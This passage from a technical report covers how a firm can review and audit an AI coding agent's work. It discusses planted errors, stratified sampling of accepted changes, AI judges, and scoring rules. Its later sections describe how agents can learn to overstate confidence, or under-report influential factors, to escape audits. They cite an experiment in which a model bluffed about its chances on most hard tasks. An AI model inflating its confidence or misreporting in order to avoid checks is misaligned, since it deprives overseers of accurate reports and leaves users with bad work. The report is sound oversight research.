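The catch rate rose from 45% with the first screen to 76% with the last. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last screen contained the same facts as the full log, but it combined them into one statement of what the action would do, with links to the supporting events. After adjustment for differences such as task type, this reorganisation reduced approvals of violations by an estimated 7.9 points, with an uncertainty interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

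People also rejected slightly more legitimate requests as the screens became more detailed. The adjusted cost rule doesn't include the cost of these rejections, so the firm should add it to the cost of review if such rejections are common. The catch rates are probably higher than they would be in everyday work, because half the requests were violations and nobody judged more than 12 requests after the practice trials.

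Showing reviewers more information doesn't always make them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a screen that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. The firm should compare formats by how many errors reviewers catch, since reviewers could like a format that doesn't help them catch more.

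#### Explaining why confidence is low

An agent may report 60% confidence because several options are reasonable or because the case is unfamiliar. The reviewer needs different help in each situation but can't tell from the number alone which one applies.

*The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) asked 136 US prescribing clinicians what they would want to see if an AI system referred a case to them. In one scenario, several treatments had good evidence and none was clearly best. In the other, the system had seen too few similar cases.

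| Preferred information | Several reasonable options | Unfamiliar case |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of competing options | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| Clinical data with no AI recommendation | 15.3% | 46.9% |

The clinicians preferred no recommendation in the unfamiliar case, but not by a majority, and some wanted both kinds of information. Most of the clinicians worked in a single university hospital system. The survey also measured what they wanted to see, which may not be what helps them make better decisions.

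These results suggest that the firm should show reviewers the alternatives when the agent was choosing between them, and only the evidence when the agent was working on unfamiliar code. The firm shouldn't rely entirely on the agent to tell which situation applies. Software can count how many past changes touched the same files, and a low count would suggest unfamiliar work.

An escalation message for a change to the payment system might contain the following:

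| Part of the message | Example |
|---|---|
| Request and limits | Retry card payments that time out. Do not change the refund code. |
| Exact change | 48 lines in two files. The system now retries a payment up to three times. |
| Reason for low confidence | The request does not specify how long to wait between attempts. The agent considered one minute and one hour. |
| Evidence | Results of the timeout tests, with links to the logs. |
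| Not checked | No test covers a payment that goes through just after the timeout. |

The last row points to the most serious risk, that a retry could charge a customer twice. A reviewer who saw only that the timeout tests passed could easily miss it. The firm should take the exact change and the test results from its own records rather than from the agent's summary, which may leave out a failed test.

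### Whether to show the agent's prediction

Seeing the agent's prediction could help reviewers decide how much effort to spend, but it could also influence their judgement.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) tested routing low-confidence judgements to people, using 1,918 factual sentences written by AI. An AI fact-checker judged whether each sentence was accurate, and its confidence was the share of up to 50 repeated judgements that agreed. For the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the system used the majority verdict of several people instead. People were right on 71.3% of those sentences and the fact-checker on 60.5%. Routing these sentences to people raised accuracy on the full set from 87.7% to 89.3%.

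The researchers then gave people different kinds of help from the fact-checker. When people saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on it too much. When they saw only its search results and selected evidence, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. But the benefit of seeing the evidence disappeared as people gained experience, and the kinds of help that steered them more strongly toward an answer began to make them less accurate. The firm may therefore need to retest its messages on the same reviewers after a few months.

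These findings conflict with the preferences of many of the clinicians, who wanted a list of options with a confidence score for each. Jain and colleagues measured accuracy rather than preferences, so their results are the better guide, although checking a sentence is a much smaller task than reviewing a code change.

The firm can get some of the benefits of both approaches by controlling the order in which the reviewer sees information. The reviewer first sees the request, the change, the evidence and the list of unchecked parts, and records a verdict. The software then reveals the agent's prediction and the agent's account of the work, and the reviewer can revise the verdict. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this kind of prior commitment to prevent anchoring. It also leaves a record of how often the agent's account changed a reviewer's mind and whether the change was an improvement.

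Anthropic similarly shows its classifier the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, to stop the agent from talking the classifier into a bad decision. When Anthropic added the explanations and the results of the agent's actions, the classifier did worse at recognising actions that went too far.

Even if the firm hides the prediction, reviewers know that a change reached them because its prediction was below the threshold, unless the firm also sends them some changes with high predictions. The two-stage verdict takes longer, and people may dislike it, so the firm could reserve it for changes where an error would do serious damage.

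### Measuring the catch rate

The firm can't calculate the catch rate from ordinary reviews, because it doesn't know how many errors the reviewers missed. It can estimate the rate by planting known errors in the review queue and counting how many the reviewers block. The dangerous commands in Anthropic's study served this purpose. Planted errors test the reviewers, unlike audits of accepted work, which check what got past the threshold.

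Suppose the firm adds ten planted errors a week to a queue of 200 reviews. This costs $500 a week, and after ten weeks the firm has results for 100 errors. If reviewers caught 50 of them, the true catch rate is probably between 40% and 60%, which puts the threshold between 0.87 and 0.92. If the firm had planted only 20 errors and reviewers caught ten, the catch rate could be anywhere from 27% to 73% and the threshold from 0.82 to 0.93.

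The result depends heavily on which errors the firm plants. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts detected 29% of the errors when the rating was wrong by two points, 41% at three points and 55% at four. If the firm planted only obvious bugs, it would overestimate its catch rate and set the threshold too high. Defects that earlier reviewers missed and users later reported would be more realistic, but a test using only those would probably underestimate the catch rate.

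The experts in that study also rarely changed their own ratings, even though they often recognised that the AI's ratings were wrong. The firm should therefore count an error as caught only if the reviewer blocks or corrects the change. A reviewer who comments that something looks odd but then approves the change has let the error through. The software must also stop every planted error from being merged, whatever the reviewer decides.

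The firm can compare catch rates for the first and last reviews of a shift to see whether fatigue is a problem. If reviewers catch 60% of planted errors in their first ten reviews and 30% after that, the firm could shorten shifts or escalate fewer changes. It could also calculate separate rates for different kinds of code, since an engineer who spots most interface bugs may miss most concurrency bugs.

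Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers who miss errors a break, a rotation or retraining. They also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge employees' performance. Reviewers who fear this may reject anything doubtful, which would raise the measured catch rate but also block more correct changes. The firm should therefore tell reviewers that it plants errors, report results for the team rather than for individuals, and track how many correct changes reviewers reject.

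## Checking a sample of the work accepted without review

Planted errors show how many mistakes reviewers miss, but the firm also needs to know how many mistakes are in the changes that nobody reviews. Suppose its agent submits 10,000 changes over ten weeks. The firm accepts 9,000 without review because the agent reported high confidence in them, and it reviews the other 1,000.

| | Changes | Share wrong | Wrong changes |
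|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence, accepted | 9,000 | 5% | 450 |
| Low confidence, reviewed | 1,000 | 40% | 400 |
| All changes | 10,000 | 8.5% | 850 |

Even if reviewers catch every error in the changes they review, the firm knows about only 400 errors. Overall, 8.5% of changes are wrong, and more than half of the errors are in changes the agent was confident about, but the firm might conclude that only 4% are wrong and that its threshold sent every error to a reviewer. Without checking any accepted work, the firm knows only that the overall error rate is between 4% (if every accepted change is correct) and 94% (if every one is wrong).

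Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It occurs when a test result determines who gets the definitive check, and Begg and Greenes published a correction for it in 1983. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of 500 people who have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those have cancer.

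Among people who had a biopsy, the scan found 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But if 5 in 40 people with normal scans have cancer, then about 50 of all 400 do. By the same calculation, about 67 of the 100 people with abnormal scans have cancer. The scan therefore finds only about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

### Estimating the error rate from a sample

The firm can correct for this bias by auditing a random sample of its accepted changes. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, describe a method for language models:

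1. Sort the outputs into bands by stated confidence.
2. Draw a random sample from each band.
3. Have people check the sampled outputs and calculate the share that is wrong in each band.
4. Multiply each band's error rate by its share of all outputs, then add the results.

As a formula:

estimated error rate = Σ (*N*ⱼ / *N*) × (*e*ⱼ / *n*ⱼ)

Band *j* contains *N*ⱼ of the *N* outputs, and people find *e*ⱼ errors in the *n*ⱼ outputs they check. In this example, the high-confidence band contains 90% of the firm's changes and the low-confidence band contains 10%. If the firm checks 100 changes from each band and finds 5 errors in the high-confidence band and 40 in the low-confidence band, the estimated overall error rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 45/200 = 22.5%.

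Sampling at random within each confidence band works even if the agent's confidence is badly miscalibrated, because confidence only determines which band an output belongs to. Each sample gives the right error rate for its band on average, and the firm knows the size of each band exactly. If an agent reports 95% confidence in work that is right only 60% of the time, the audit will find errors in about 40% of the outputs it samples from that work. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, the bands will have similar error rates and the method will be about as precise as a plain random sample.

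The firm has to select changes at random within each band. If engineers choose changes that look suspicious, the estimated error rate will be too high. Bug reports can't replace the sample, because they cover only the errors that somebody noticed. The firm's reviewers already check every change in the low-confidence band, so the firm can use all its audits on accepted changes and divide those changes into narrower bands.

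### How precise the estimate is

Choi and colleagues tested the method on GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions. They had the answer key, so they could simulate audits that revealed only some of the results and compare the estimates with the model's true accuracy of 80.5%. They ran 5,000 simulated audits for each way of dividing the checks.

With 200 checks divided equally among the bands, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points. Dividing the checks in proportion to band size reduced it to 2.46 points. Most of GPT-5.5's answers fell into a few large bands, so dividing the checks equally used too many on small ones. A plain random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points, so equal division was worse than not using bands at all. Proportional division would need about a fifth fewer checks than the random sample for the same precision.

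In the ten-week example, 200 checks divided among the bands in proportion to their size would give an estimated overall error rate of 8.5%, plus or minus about 3.5 percentage points. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 2,000 checks.

The estimate is especially unstable when the audit finds only a few errors. If the firm checks 40 of its 9,000 accepted changes, each error it finds adds 225 to the estimated total. If the true error rate is 5%, the firm would find two errors on average but could easily find none or four.

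| Errors found in 40 checks | Estimated errors in accepted changes | Estimated share of all errors sent to review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 225 | 64% |
| 2 | 450 | 47% |
| 4 | 900 | 31% |

AUROC has the same problem. Cronin and Vickers simulated a screening programme of 5,000 people in which the test's true AUROC was 0.75. When 10% of people had the definitive check, mostly those with high test scores, 95% of the corrected estimates fell between 0.58 and 0.86. When 60% had it, the range narrowed to 0.71 to 0.79. The firm should therefore be cautious about any AUROC it calculates mainly from escalated work.

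#### Errors made by the auditors

The people who carry out the audit also make mistakes. If *e* is the true error rate, *r* is their catch rate and *f* is the share of correct changes they wrongly reject, then

share found wrong = *r* × *e* + *f* × (1 − *e*)

which gives

*e* = (share found wrong − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Suppose auditors mark 5% of accepted changes as wrong. If they catch half of all errors and never reject a correct change, the true error rate is 10%. If they also reject 2% of correct changes, it is about 6%. Even a low rate of false alarms matters because most changes are correct. The firm can estimate what share of errors auditors catch by planting some, and the false-alarm rate by having a second person examine the changes that auditors reject.

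Audits should be more thorough than ordinary reviews, because each one represents many unchecked changes. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes how the US tax agency does this. The agency randomly selects about 15,000 tax returns a year to estimate how much tax people underreport, and examines them almost line by line. Its other audits target returns that look risky and usually cover only specific issues.

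Checking only part of a long change may reveal very little. In *More Claims, Less Evidence*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) studied documents made up of separate factual claims. If two claims are false, a reviewer who checks five at random misses both 22% of the time in a document with 10 claims, and 88% of the time in one with 80. If half of all documents contain no false claims and the rest contain two, passing this check raises the chance that a document has no false claims from 50% to 82% for the short documents, but only to 53% for the long ones. An auditor who reads a fixed number of lines would similarly miss more of the errors in large code changes.

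### Using an AI judge

The firm could ask a second model to judge every accepted change, but people would still have to check some of its judgements to measure how often it is wrong. If the judge accepts a share *s* of correct outputs, a share *a* of wrong outputs and a share *q* of all outputs, then

share of outputs that are correct = (*q* − *a*) / (*s* − *a*)

If the gap between *s* and *a* is small, a small error in any of these three numbers produces a large error in the answer. A highly accurate judge can still have a small gap, as this comparison of two imaginary judges shows. It assumes that 90% of changes are correct, and its last row uses the formula from Choi and colleagues.

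| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct changes accepted | 98% | 90% |
| Wrong changes accepted | 70% | 10% |
| Accuracy | 91% | 90% |
| Gap | 28 points | 80 points |
| Human checks needed, compared with a plain random audit | 4.2 times as many | 1.6 times as many |

The lenient judge is slightly more accurate because it accepts nearly everything and most changes are correct. But if the agent's error rate doubled to 20%, the lenient judge's acceptance rate would fall only from 95% to 92%. The strict judge's would fall from 82% to 74%, which is much easier to detect. Even so, the firm would need more human checks to measure the strict judge's mistakes than to audit the changes directly.

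Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers, which made 56 pairs. Using the judge would have reduced the number of human checks in only six pairs on multiple-choice text questions, and in none on questions with images. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but using it as the judge would have required four times as many human checks as a plain random audit. The largest reduction, about 31%, came when GPT-5.5 judged Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model. These comparisons favoured the judges because they assumed unlimited free judgements and a ready supply of answers already known to be correct or wrong.

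An LLM judge may be more useful for deciding which work people should check. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) finds the largest savings when the judge predicts human ratings well for most of the work but poorly for the rest, because people can then concentrate on the rest.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, sorted outputs into bands by automatic score and based their estimate only on human verdicts. When they used ten bands, also adjusting the estimate with the scores reduced its mean squared error by only another 1% to 5% in their main tests, on human preferences and answers with cited evidence. The firm could likewise sort changes into bands by the judge's score, the agent's confidence or both, and have people count the errors.

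### How many checks a claim needs

If an audit finds no errors, the true error rate could still be above zero. When a share *p* of the work is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in *n* random checks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so the firm can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/*n*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended that surgeons who reported no complications use this rule for samples of more than 30 patients. Drug-safety specialists also use it when a side effect doesn't appear in trials (*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*).

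The firm therefore needs 300 clean checks to claim that fewer than 1% of its accepted changes are wrong, and 3,000 to claim fewer than 0.1%. (The earlier figure of 230 for a 1% cap was for 90% certainty.) If one of the checks finds an error, the firm needs about 475 checks in total to support the 1% claim. The claim also applies only to the work the firm sampled. If 50 of the 300 clean checks were on payment code, the firm can conclude only that the error rate for payment code is probably below 6%.

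When errors are more common, even 300 checks may not be enough to decide whether to skip review. If the firm finds 15 errors, the true error rate is probably between 3% and 8%. At $1,000 per error, skipping review costs between $30 and $80 per change on average, while a review costs $50. The firm might need more checks before deciding whether to review more changes or give the agent less freedom.

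#### Rare but severe errors

Random audits are unlikely to find very rare errors, even if those errors account for most of the expected loss. Suppose one accepted change in 10,000 deletes customer data. At 900 accepted changes a week, this would happen about five times a year, but a sample of 300 changes would have only a 3% chance of including a deletion. If each deletion costs $1 million, deletions add $100 to the average cost of an accepted change. Ordinary errors, which occur in 5% of accepted changes and cost $1,000 each, add only $50. The audit could therefore measure ordinary errors well and still miss two thirds of the expected loss.

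Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, encountered this problem with a model trained to compare secret tokens without leaking information through timing. The model typically never failed in 2,000 runs, and measuring its failure rate directly took hundreds of thousands of runs. They developed a method that makes the model fail more often, measures those failures and calculates the normal rate from them. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the direct measurement. The method needed about 1,000 labelled runs for failures as rare as one in 100,000.

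Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, changed a model's weights to make rare outputs more common, then corrected for the change. They tested this on events as rare as one in a billion, using models with at most 2.6 billion parameters.

Both methods need access to the model's internals and a definition of the failure. A firm that rents a commercial agent usually lacks this access, and nobody can define every serious failure in advance. The firm can instead limit the agent's permissions and have a person review any attempt to delete data, however confident the agent is.

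### Where to spend the checks

Assigning checks in proportion to *N*ⱼ × √(*p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ)), where *N*ⱼ is the size of band *j* and *p*ⱼ is its error rate, gives the most precise estimate of the overall error rate. Large bands and bands with error rates closer to 50% get more checks. In the ten-week example, the firm would assign 160 checks to the high-confidence band and 40 to the low-confidence band, instead of 180 and 20. This would reduce the typical error only from 1.8 to 1.7 points. The gain was also small in the simulated audits of GPT-5.5, where the typical error was 2.41 points with the ideal division and 2.46 with proportional shares.

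The firm doesn't know the error rates before the audit, but it could estimate them from the first few checks in each band and use the estimates to divide the remaining checks among the bands. Averaging all the results could then introduce bias, because the early results influenced how many later checks each band received. Choi and colleagues avoid this by treating the outputs checked first as known and using only the later checks to estimate the error rate in the rest of the band.

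The choice matters more if the firm wants separate estimates for several kinds of work. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, developed a method that chooses each human check using the results so far. It goes to the task with the highest value of

importance × estimated variability / (cost × checks so far²)

Variability is how much human answers still vary after taking the AI's prediction into account. For example, two equally important tasks might cost the same to check and have had ten checks each. If their variabilities are 4 and 1, their values are 0.04 and 0.01, so the more variable task gets the next check. Over time, it gets twice as many checks as the other. The method also raises the priority of tasks with few checks, in case their early results made them look less variable than they are.

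In simulations with 100 tasks, this method needed up to 22.7% fewer human labels than equal allocation to reach the same accuracy. On a real survey with 68 questions, the largest saving was 4.5%, and equal allocation was more accurate below about 1,650 labels, or 24 per question. The main cause was questions with only two possible answers. If the first few people gave the same answer to one of these, the method underestimated how much answers varied and assigned too few further labels.

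The firm's audits would be vulnerable to the same problem, because each change is either correct or wrong and most are correct. At an error rate of 5%, the first ten checks find no errors 60% of the time. Liu and colleagues also found that unequal allocation can make estimates worse when outputs with high confidence scores vary more in quality than the scores suggest. They recommend starting with checks in proportion to band size. The firm could do this and adjust the shares once it has several months of results.

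The firm may also want its audits to find as many errors as possible so that it can fix them. But when Henderson and colleagues tested ways of selecting tax returns for audit, choosing only those with the highest predicted underreporting gave substantially biased estimates of the total. Adding a small number of random audits greatly reduced the bias but wasn't guaranteed to remove it.

They also developed a method that selects risky returns more often and weights each result by the inverse of its chance of selection. The resulting estimate is right on average but less precise. If the firm used this method, an audited change with a 2% chance of selection would count as 50 changes, and one with a 20% chance would count as five. Every accepted change would need some chance of selection, which could also deter agents from overstating their confidence.

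## Removing the incentive to overstate confidence

The firm accepts the changes with the highest predictions and audits only some of them, so an agent can reduce the checking of its work by stating higher confidence. If the agent's reward depends on how many of its changes are accepted, it can get more reward by overstating its confidence than by reporting it accurately.

Recalibration can remove a steady exaggeration, but it can't separate sound changes from doubtful ones if the agent states 99% for both.

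### How training can produce overstatement

An agent can learn to overstate its confidence without any plan to deceive. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earned a reward, whatever the reason for the reward.

Suppose the firm trains its agent by giving it one point for every change that enters the codebase. For a group of similar changes, 80% of them correct, the agent states 90% confidence for some and 97% for others, roughly at random. The threshold is 95%, so every change at 97% enters without review and earns a point. Changes at 90% go to reviewers, who block two thirds of the wrong ones, so these changes earn an average of 0.87 points. Training would gradually make the agent state 97% confidence more often, without improving its code.

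The firm could cause the same problem without training anything. If it tried several prompts and kept the one that led to the most merged changes, it would tend to favour prompts that inflate the agent's predictions.

### Why a proper scoring rule is not enough

One possible remedy is to charge the agent for inaccurate predictions, using a proper scoring rule such as the squared error. If a change has a true chance *p* of being correct and the agent states *q*, the expected squared error is

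*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

As with the Brier score, this is lowest when *q* = *p*.

But the firm can calculate the error only for changes it checks. Suppose it audits confident changes less often, with an audit chance of 1 − *q*, and charges the agent only when it carries out an audit. The expected charge is then

(1 − *q*) × [*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²]

An agent that states 100% never faces an audit and pays nothing, however poor its work is.

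The firm can add an audit floor, a minimum chance of an audit whatever confidence the agent reports. With a floor of 10%, the audit chance becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − *q*). The table shows what happens when a change has a 60% chance of being correct.

| | Agent states 60% | Agent states 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected squared error | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| **No floor** | | |
| Audit chance | 40% | 0% |
| Expected charge | 0.10 | 0 |
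| **10% floor** | | |
| Audit chance | 46% | 10% |
| Expected charge | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Expected charge, each charge divided by the audit chance | 0.24 | 0.40 |

With the floor alone, the agent's expected penalty for stating 100% is still less than half its expected penalty for stating its true confidence. The floor has to exceed 37.5% before stating 100% has a higher expected penalty than telling the truth. Even with a floor of 40%, the agent would minimize its expected penalty by stating about 74%, because a small overstatement hardly raises the squared error but lowers the chance of an audit.

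Dividing each penalty by the chance of an audit removes the advantage of overstating confidence. If the agent states 100% confidence, the firm audits one change in ten and multiplies the squared error by ten, so the average penalty is the same as if it had audited every change. This requires a minimum audit chance, because without one the firm would never audit changes stated at 100%.

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, proved a more general version of this result. They studied a decision maker who asks experts what would happen under each possible action, then takes one action and sees only its result. In their example, a company chooses between solar and wind energy, and it pays an expert for improving on an existing forecast. The forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance of profit and wind a two-fifths chance. The expert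 agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one third.

If the expert reports this honestly, the company chooses wind, never learns how solar would have done, and pays nothing for the correction. If the expert falsely claims that wind can't make a profit, the company chooses solar and the expert can expect a payment for the better solar forecast. To make honesty the expert's best strategy, the company has to give every action some chance of being chosen and divide the expert's score by the probability of the action it takes. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per test. Students will prepare for every question if any question might be graded and the less likely ones carry more weight.

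Their remedy is expensive for the company because it must sometimes invest in the option it believes is worse. Using the remedy to route AI agents' work costs less, since the firm only has to pay for some reviews it would otherwise have skipped.

#### The cost in noisier scores

Dividing by the audit chance makes individual scores much less predictable. Suppose an agent honestly states 95% confidence in a change that turns out to be wrong. With full auditing, the penalty would be 0.90. With the 10% floor, the audit chance is 14.5%, so the penalty is usually zero but occasionally 6.2. The average is still 0.90, but the agent's total for a week depends heavily on a few audits. If the firm uses the scores for training, it needs more examples to get a clear signal.

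*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in two simulated workflows with six agents each. Cutting the audit chance from 100% to 10% raised the variance of the agents' payments to 15 times its original level in one workflow and 30 times in the other. At the 10% chance, more than half of the rounds had no audits.

The firm can limit the noise because it already reviews every change below the threshold. It can count each of those changes once in the scoring and give extra weight only to the accepted changes it audits. If every accepted change had a 10% chance of being audited, each audited one would count ten times.

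### When acceptance itself pays

Even a correctly weighted score fails if the agent is also rewarded when its work is accepted. Suppose a change has a 90% chance of being correct, and changes skip review when the agent states at least 95% confidence. If the agent states 90%, its expected squared error is 0.09. If it states 95%, the expected error rises only to 0.0925 and the change skips review. The agent therefore gains by overstating its confidence if the reward for acceptance outweighs the 0.0025 increase in expected error.

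Zhou and colleagues proved this for agents competing for a limited number of places. Overstating by an amount *d* pays whenever

benefit of selection > *η* × *d*²

where *η* is the weight on the squared-error score. For a change just below the threshold, *d* is tiny and *d*² is smaller still. The firm can raise *η* to shrink the range in which overstating pays, but no finite weight removes it.

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) analyses the same conflict with a human forecaster. A mayor will hold a ceremony in the park, or rent a banquet hall if rain is likely. The forecaster gets a small kickback if the mayor rents the hall, so a proper score alone may not stop the forecaster from exaggerating the chance of rain. Boutilier combines the proper score with a payment that exactly cancels the forecaster's interest in the decision. To set that payment, the mayor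 has to know how large the kickback is. If the mayor knows it only roughly, the method can limit the exaggeration but can't guarantee honesty.

Zhou and colleagues tested these ideas with six agents, using two small Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that competed for two places on each of 200 web-search queries. The researchers fixed each agent's search result and initial confidence, then asked it to report its confidence again under different payoffs. When agents were rewarded for being selected, they raised their confidence by 22 points compared with a neutral request, and 96% of those that could cross the selection cutoff by overstating did so. Adding a proper score reduced the increase to 7 points, but 52% still crossed the cutoff.

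In another test, the agents could use a tool that listed the expected payoff of every possible report. With the proper score alone, 75% crossed the cutoff. With Boutilier's compensation added, 2% did. However, this result depended on knowing the benefit precisely. In simulations where the assumed benefit was off by 5%, the compensated system chose the same agents as honest reports would have in about 15% of cases. A more elaborate version, which also charged agents for displacing others, did so in 46.5%.

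A firm that rents a commercial agent is unlikely to achieve such precision, because it doesn't know what the developer rewarded during training. It can at least avoid adding its own reward for acceptance.

### The Confidence Game

Reputation might keep an agent honest where scores can't, because people stop trusting an agent whose confident work keeps failing. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies how well this works when the agent earns a fee for every task it receives.

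In their model, a user can do a task herself or delegate it to an agent. A finished task is worth 1.00. Doing it herself always succeeds but takes effort worth 0.50, while delegating incurs a fee of 0.10 and may fail. The agent knows whether its chance of success is 85% (an easy task) or 15% (a hard one), and it reports one of these two numbers. The user should delegate if the true chance is above 60%, because her expected gain after the fee is then more than the 0.50 she gains by doing the task herself.

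The game lasts two rounds, and the agent collects its fee whether or not it succeeds. Some agents always report honestly, and others report whatever earns them the most. The user doesn't know which kind she has or how often the agent's tasks will be easy. She learns whether the agent succeeded only if she delegates.

#### Why honesty unravels

Suppose the user believes that every agent reports honestly. If an agent reports 85% and fails, she attributes the failure to bad luck, since 15% of easy tasks fail anyway. An agent with a hard task can therefore report 85% and collect the fee without losing trust for dishonesty. Honest reporting is then no longer the agent's best choice, so the user's belief is wrong. Arghal and colleagues proved that honest reporting by every agent can't be an equilibrium in either round, except where the report doesn't affect the agent's earnings.

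Reputation limits bluffing in some cases. If one failure would cost the agent the user's trust, and the next fee matters enough compared with the current one, the agent bluffs on only some of its hard tasks. But if its reputation is strong enough that the user would still trust it after a failure, it bluffs on all of them. In this model, the trust an agent gains from a good record makes overstatement safer for it, so the firm has a reason to keep auditing an agent that has performed well for months.

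#### What a language model did

The researchers had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, play the agent. They told it the rules, the payoffs, how much the user trusted it and its true chance of success on the task. Because it knew this chance, it couldn't overstate its confidence by mistake.

The model reported an 85% chance of success on 56% of the tasks where its actual chance was 15%. It called easy tasks hard less than 2% of the time. It overstated its chances about 15 percentage points more often when the user was 90% sure of its honesty than when she was 10% sure.

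The model bluffed less often than the theory predicts, on 72% of hard tasks in situations where bluffing every time was the only equilibrium. The numbers it gave for its expected payoffs suggest this was because it underestimated the chance that the user would delegate after a high report. It put that chance at 68% on average in cases where she was certain to delegate.

A second experiment used real multiple-choice mathematics questions, so the model had to estimate its own chance of being right. It answered each question once normally and once as a player in the game.

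| | Ordinary question | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Accuracy | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Overconfidence | 9.6 points | 19.2 points |
| Confidence on correct answers minus confidence on wrong ones | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
| Accuracy when confidence was 90% or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The game doubled the model's overconfidence and halved the difference in confidence between its right and wrong answers. Among answers with a confidence of 90% or more, the share that were wrong rose from 13% to 26%. The average confidence of those answers was about 98% in both conditions, so a user could not tell from the reports that more of them were wrong. In the game, 56% of all reports were exactly 100%, so a firm could not rank those answers against each other.

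The doubling is weaker evidence of deliberate overstatement than it looks, because higher confidence accounts for only 3.5 points of the 9.6-point increase. Lower accuracy accounts for the other 6.1 points. The researchers did not find out why accuracy fell. They tried a shorter prompt, a longer limit on the answer and a prompt without the instruction to reason about the game, but accuracy fell each time.

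#### What the overstatement costs

To estimate the harm, Arghal and colleagues calculated how much a user gains from an honest agent compared with doing every task herself. They then calculated how much of that gain she loses if strategic agents bluff as often as the model did. A user who takes the reports at face value loses 68% of the gain.

The loss comes from hard tasks that the user delegates because the agent bluffs. Suppose a strategic agent faces 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones. Delegating an easy task gains the user 0.25 compared with doing it herself, and delegating a hard one loses her 0.45. If the agent reports honestly, she delegates only the easy tasks and gains 12.5. If it bluffs on 56% of the hard tasks, she also delegates those 28 and loses 12.6 on them, which cancels the gain.

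If the user knew how often the agent overstates its confidence, she would know that tasks it reports at 85% really succeed just under 60% of the time. She would then do better to ignore the agent and do everything herself. This would avoid the bad delegations, but she would still miss the 12.5 she could have gained from an honest agent. The researchers calculated that 71% of the loss was of this kind, because the reports no longer contained the information the user needed. A user who understood the agent's behaviour could recover only the remaining 29%.

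The 68% figure depends on the prices in the game and on an assumption about the second and final round. The experiment measured only first-round reports, and the researchers assumed that strategic agents always bluff in the second round because they have no future trust to protect. About two thirds of the loss came from that round. The firm shouldn't use 68% to forecast its own losses, but the split between lost information and misplaced trust is relevant to it. Recalibration helps the firm in the same way that understanding the agent helps the user, so it has the same limits.

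### Whether agents overstate when nobody states the payoffs

The prompt told gpt-oss-120b that it was "STRATEGIC", that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth and that its goal was to maximise its payoff. A coding agent at work normally receives no such instructions. The experiment therefore shows that a model can exploit a confidence report when given that goal, but provides little evidence of how often agents do so unprompted. The bluffing rate also depended on the prompt's wording, ranging from 56% to 86% across the prompts the researchers used to measure it. It was lowest when the model had to write out the expected payoffs of both reports before choosing.

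In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models with and without stated payoffs. They asked the models which parts of a question had influenced their answers. In one example, a model chooses between two job candidates and then rates the importance of factors such as punctuality, experience and race. The researchers can check a rating by changing only that factor and seeing whether the answer changes. Each check costs money, so they can't check every factor.

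If checks are concentrated on the factors a model rates as important, the model can avoid them by rating everything as unimportant. That model has an incentive to under-report importance, whereas the firm's agent has an incentive to overstate its confidence, because in each case the false report attracts less checking.

A simulated agent that always maximised its expected score hid 37% of the factors when checks were proportional to its ratings. It reported every factor truthfully when the chance of a check didn't depend on the ratings. Assigning 10% of the checks regardless of the ratings restored about 98% truthful reporting. The pattern was the same with three different proper scoring rules. A bonus for reporting factors led to the opposite problem, with the agent exaggerating factors that had no influence.

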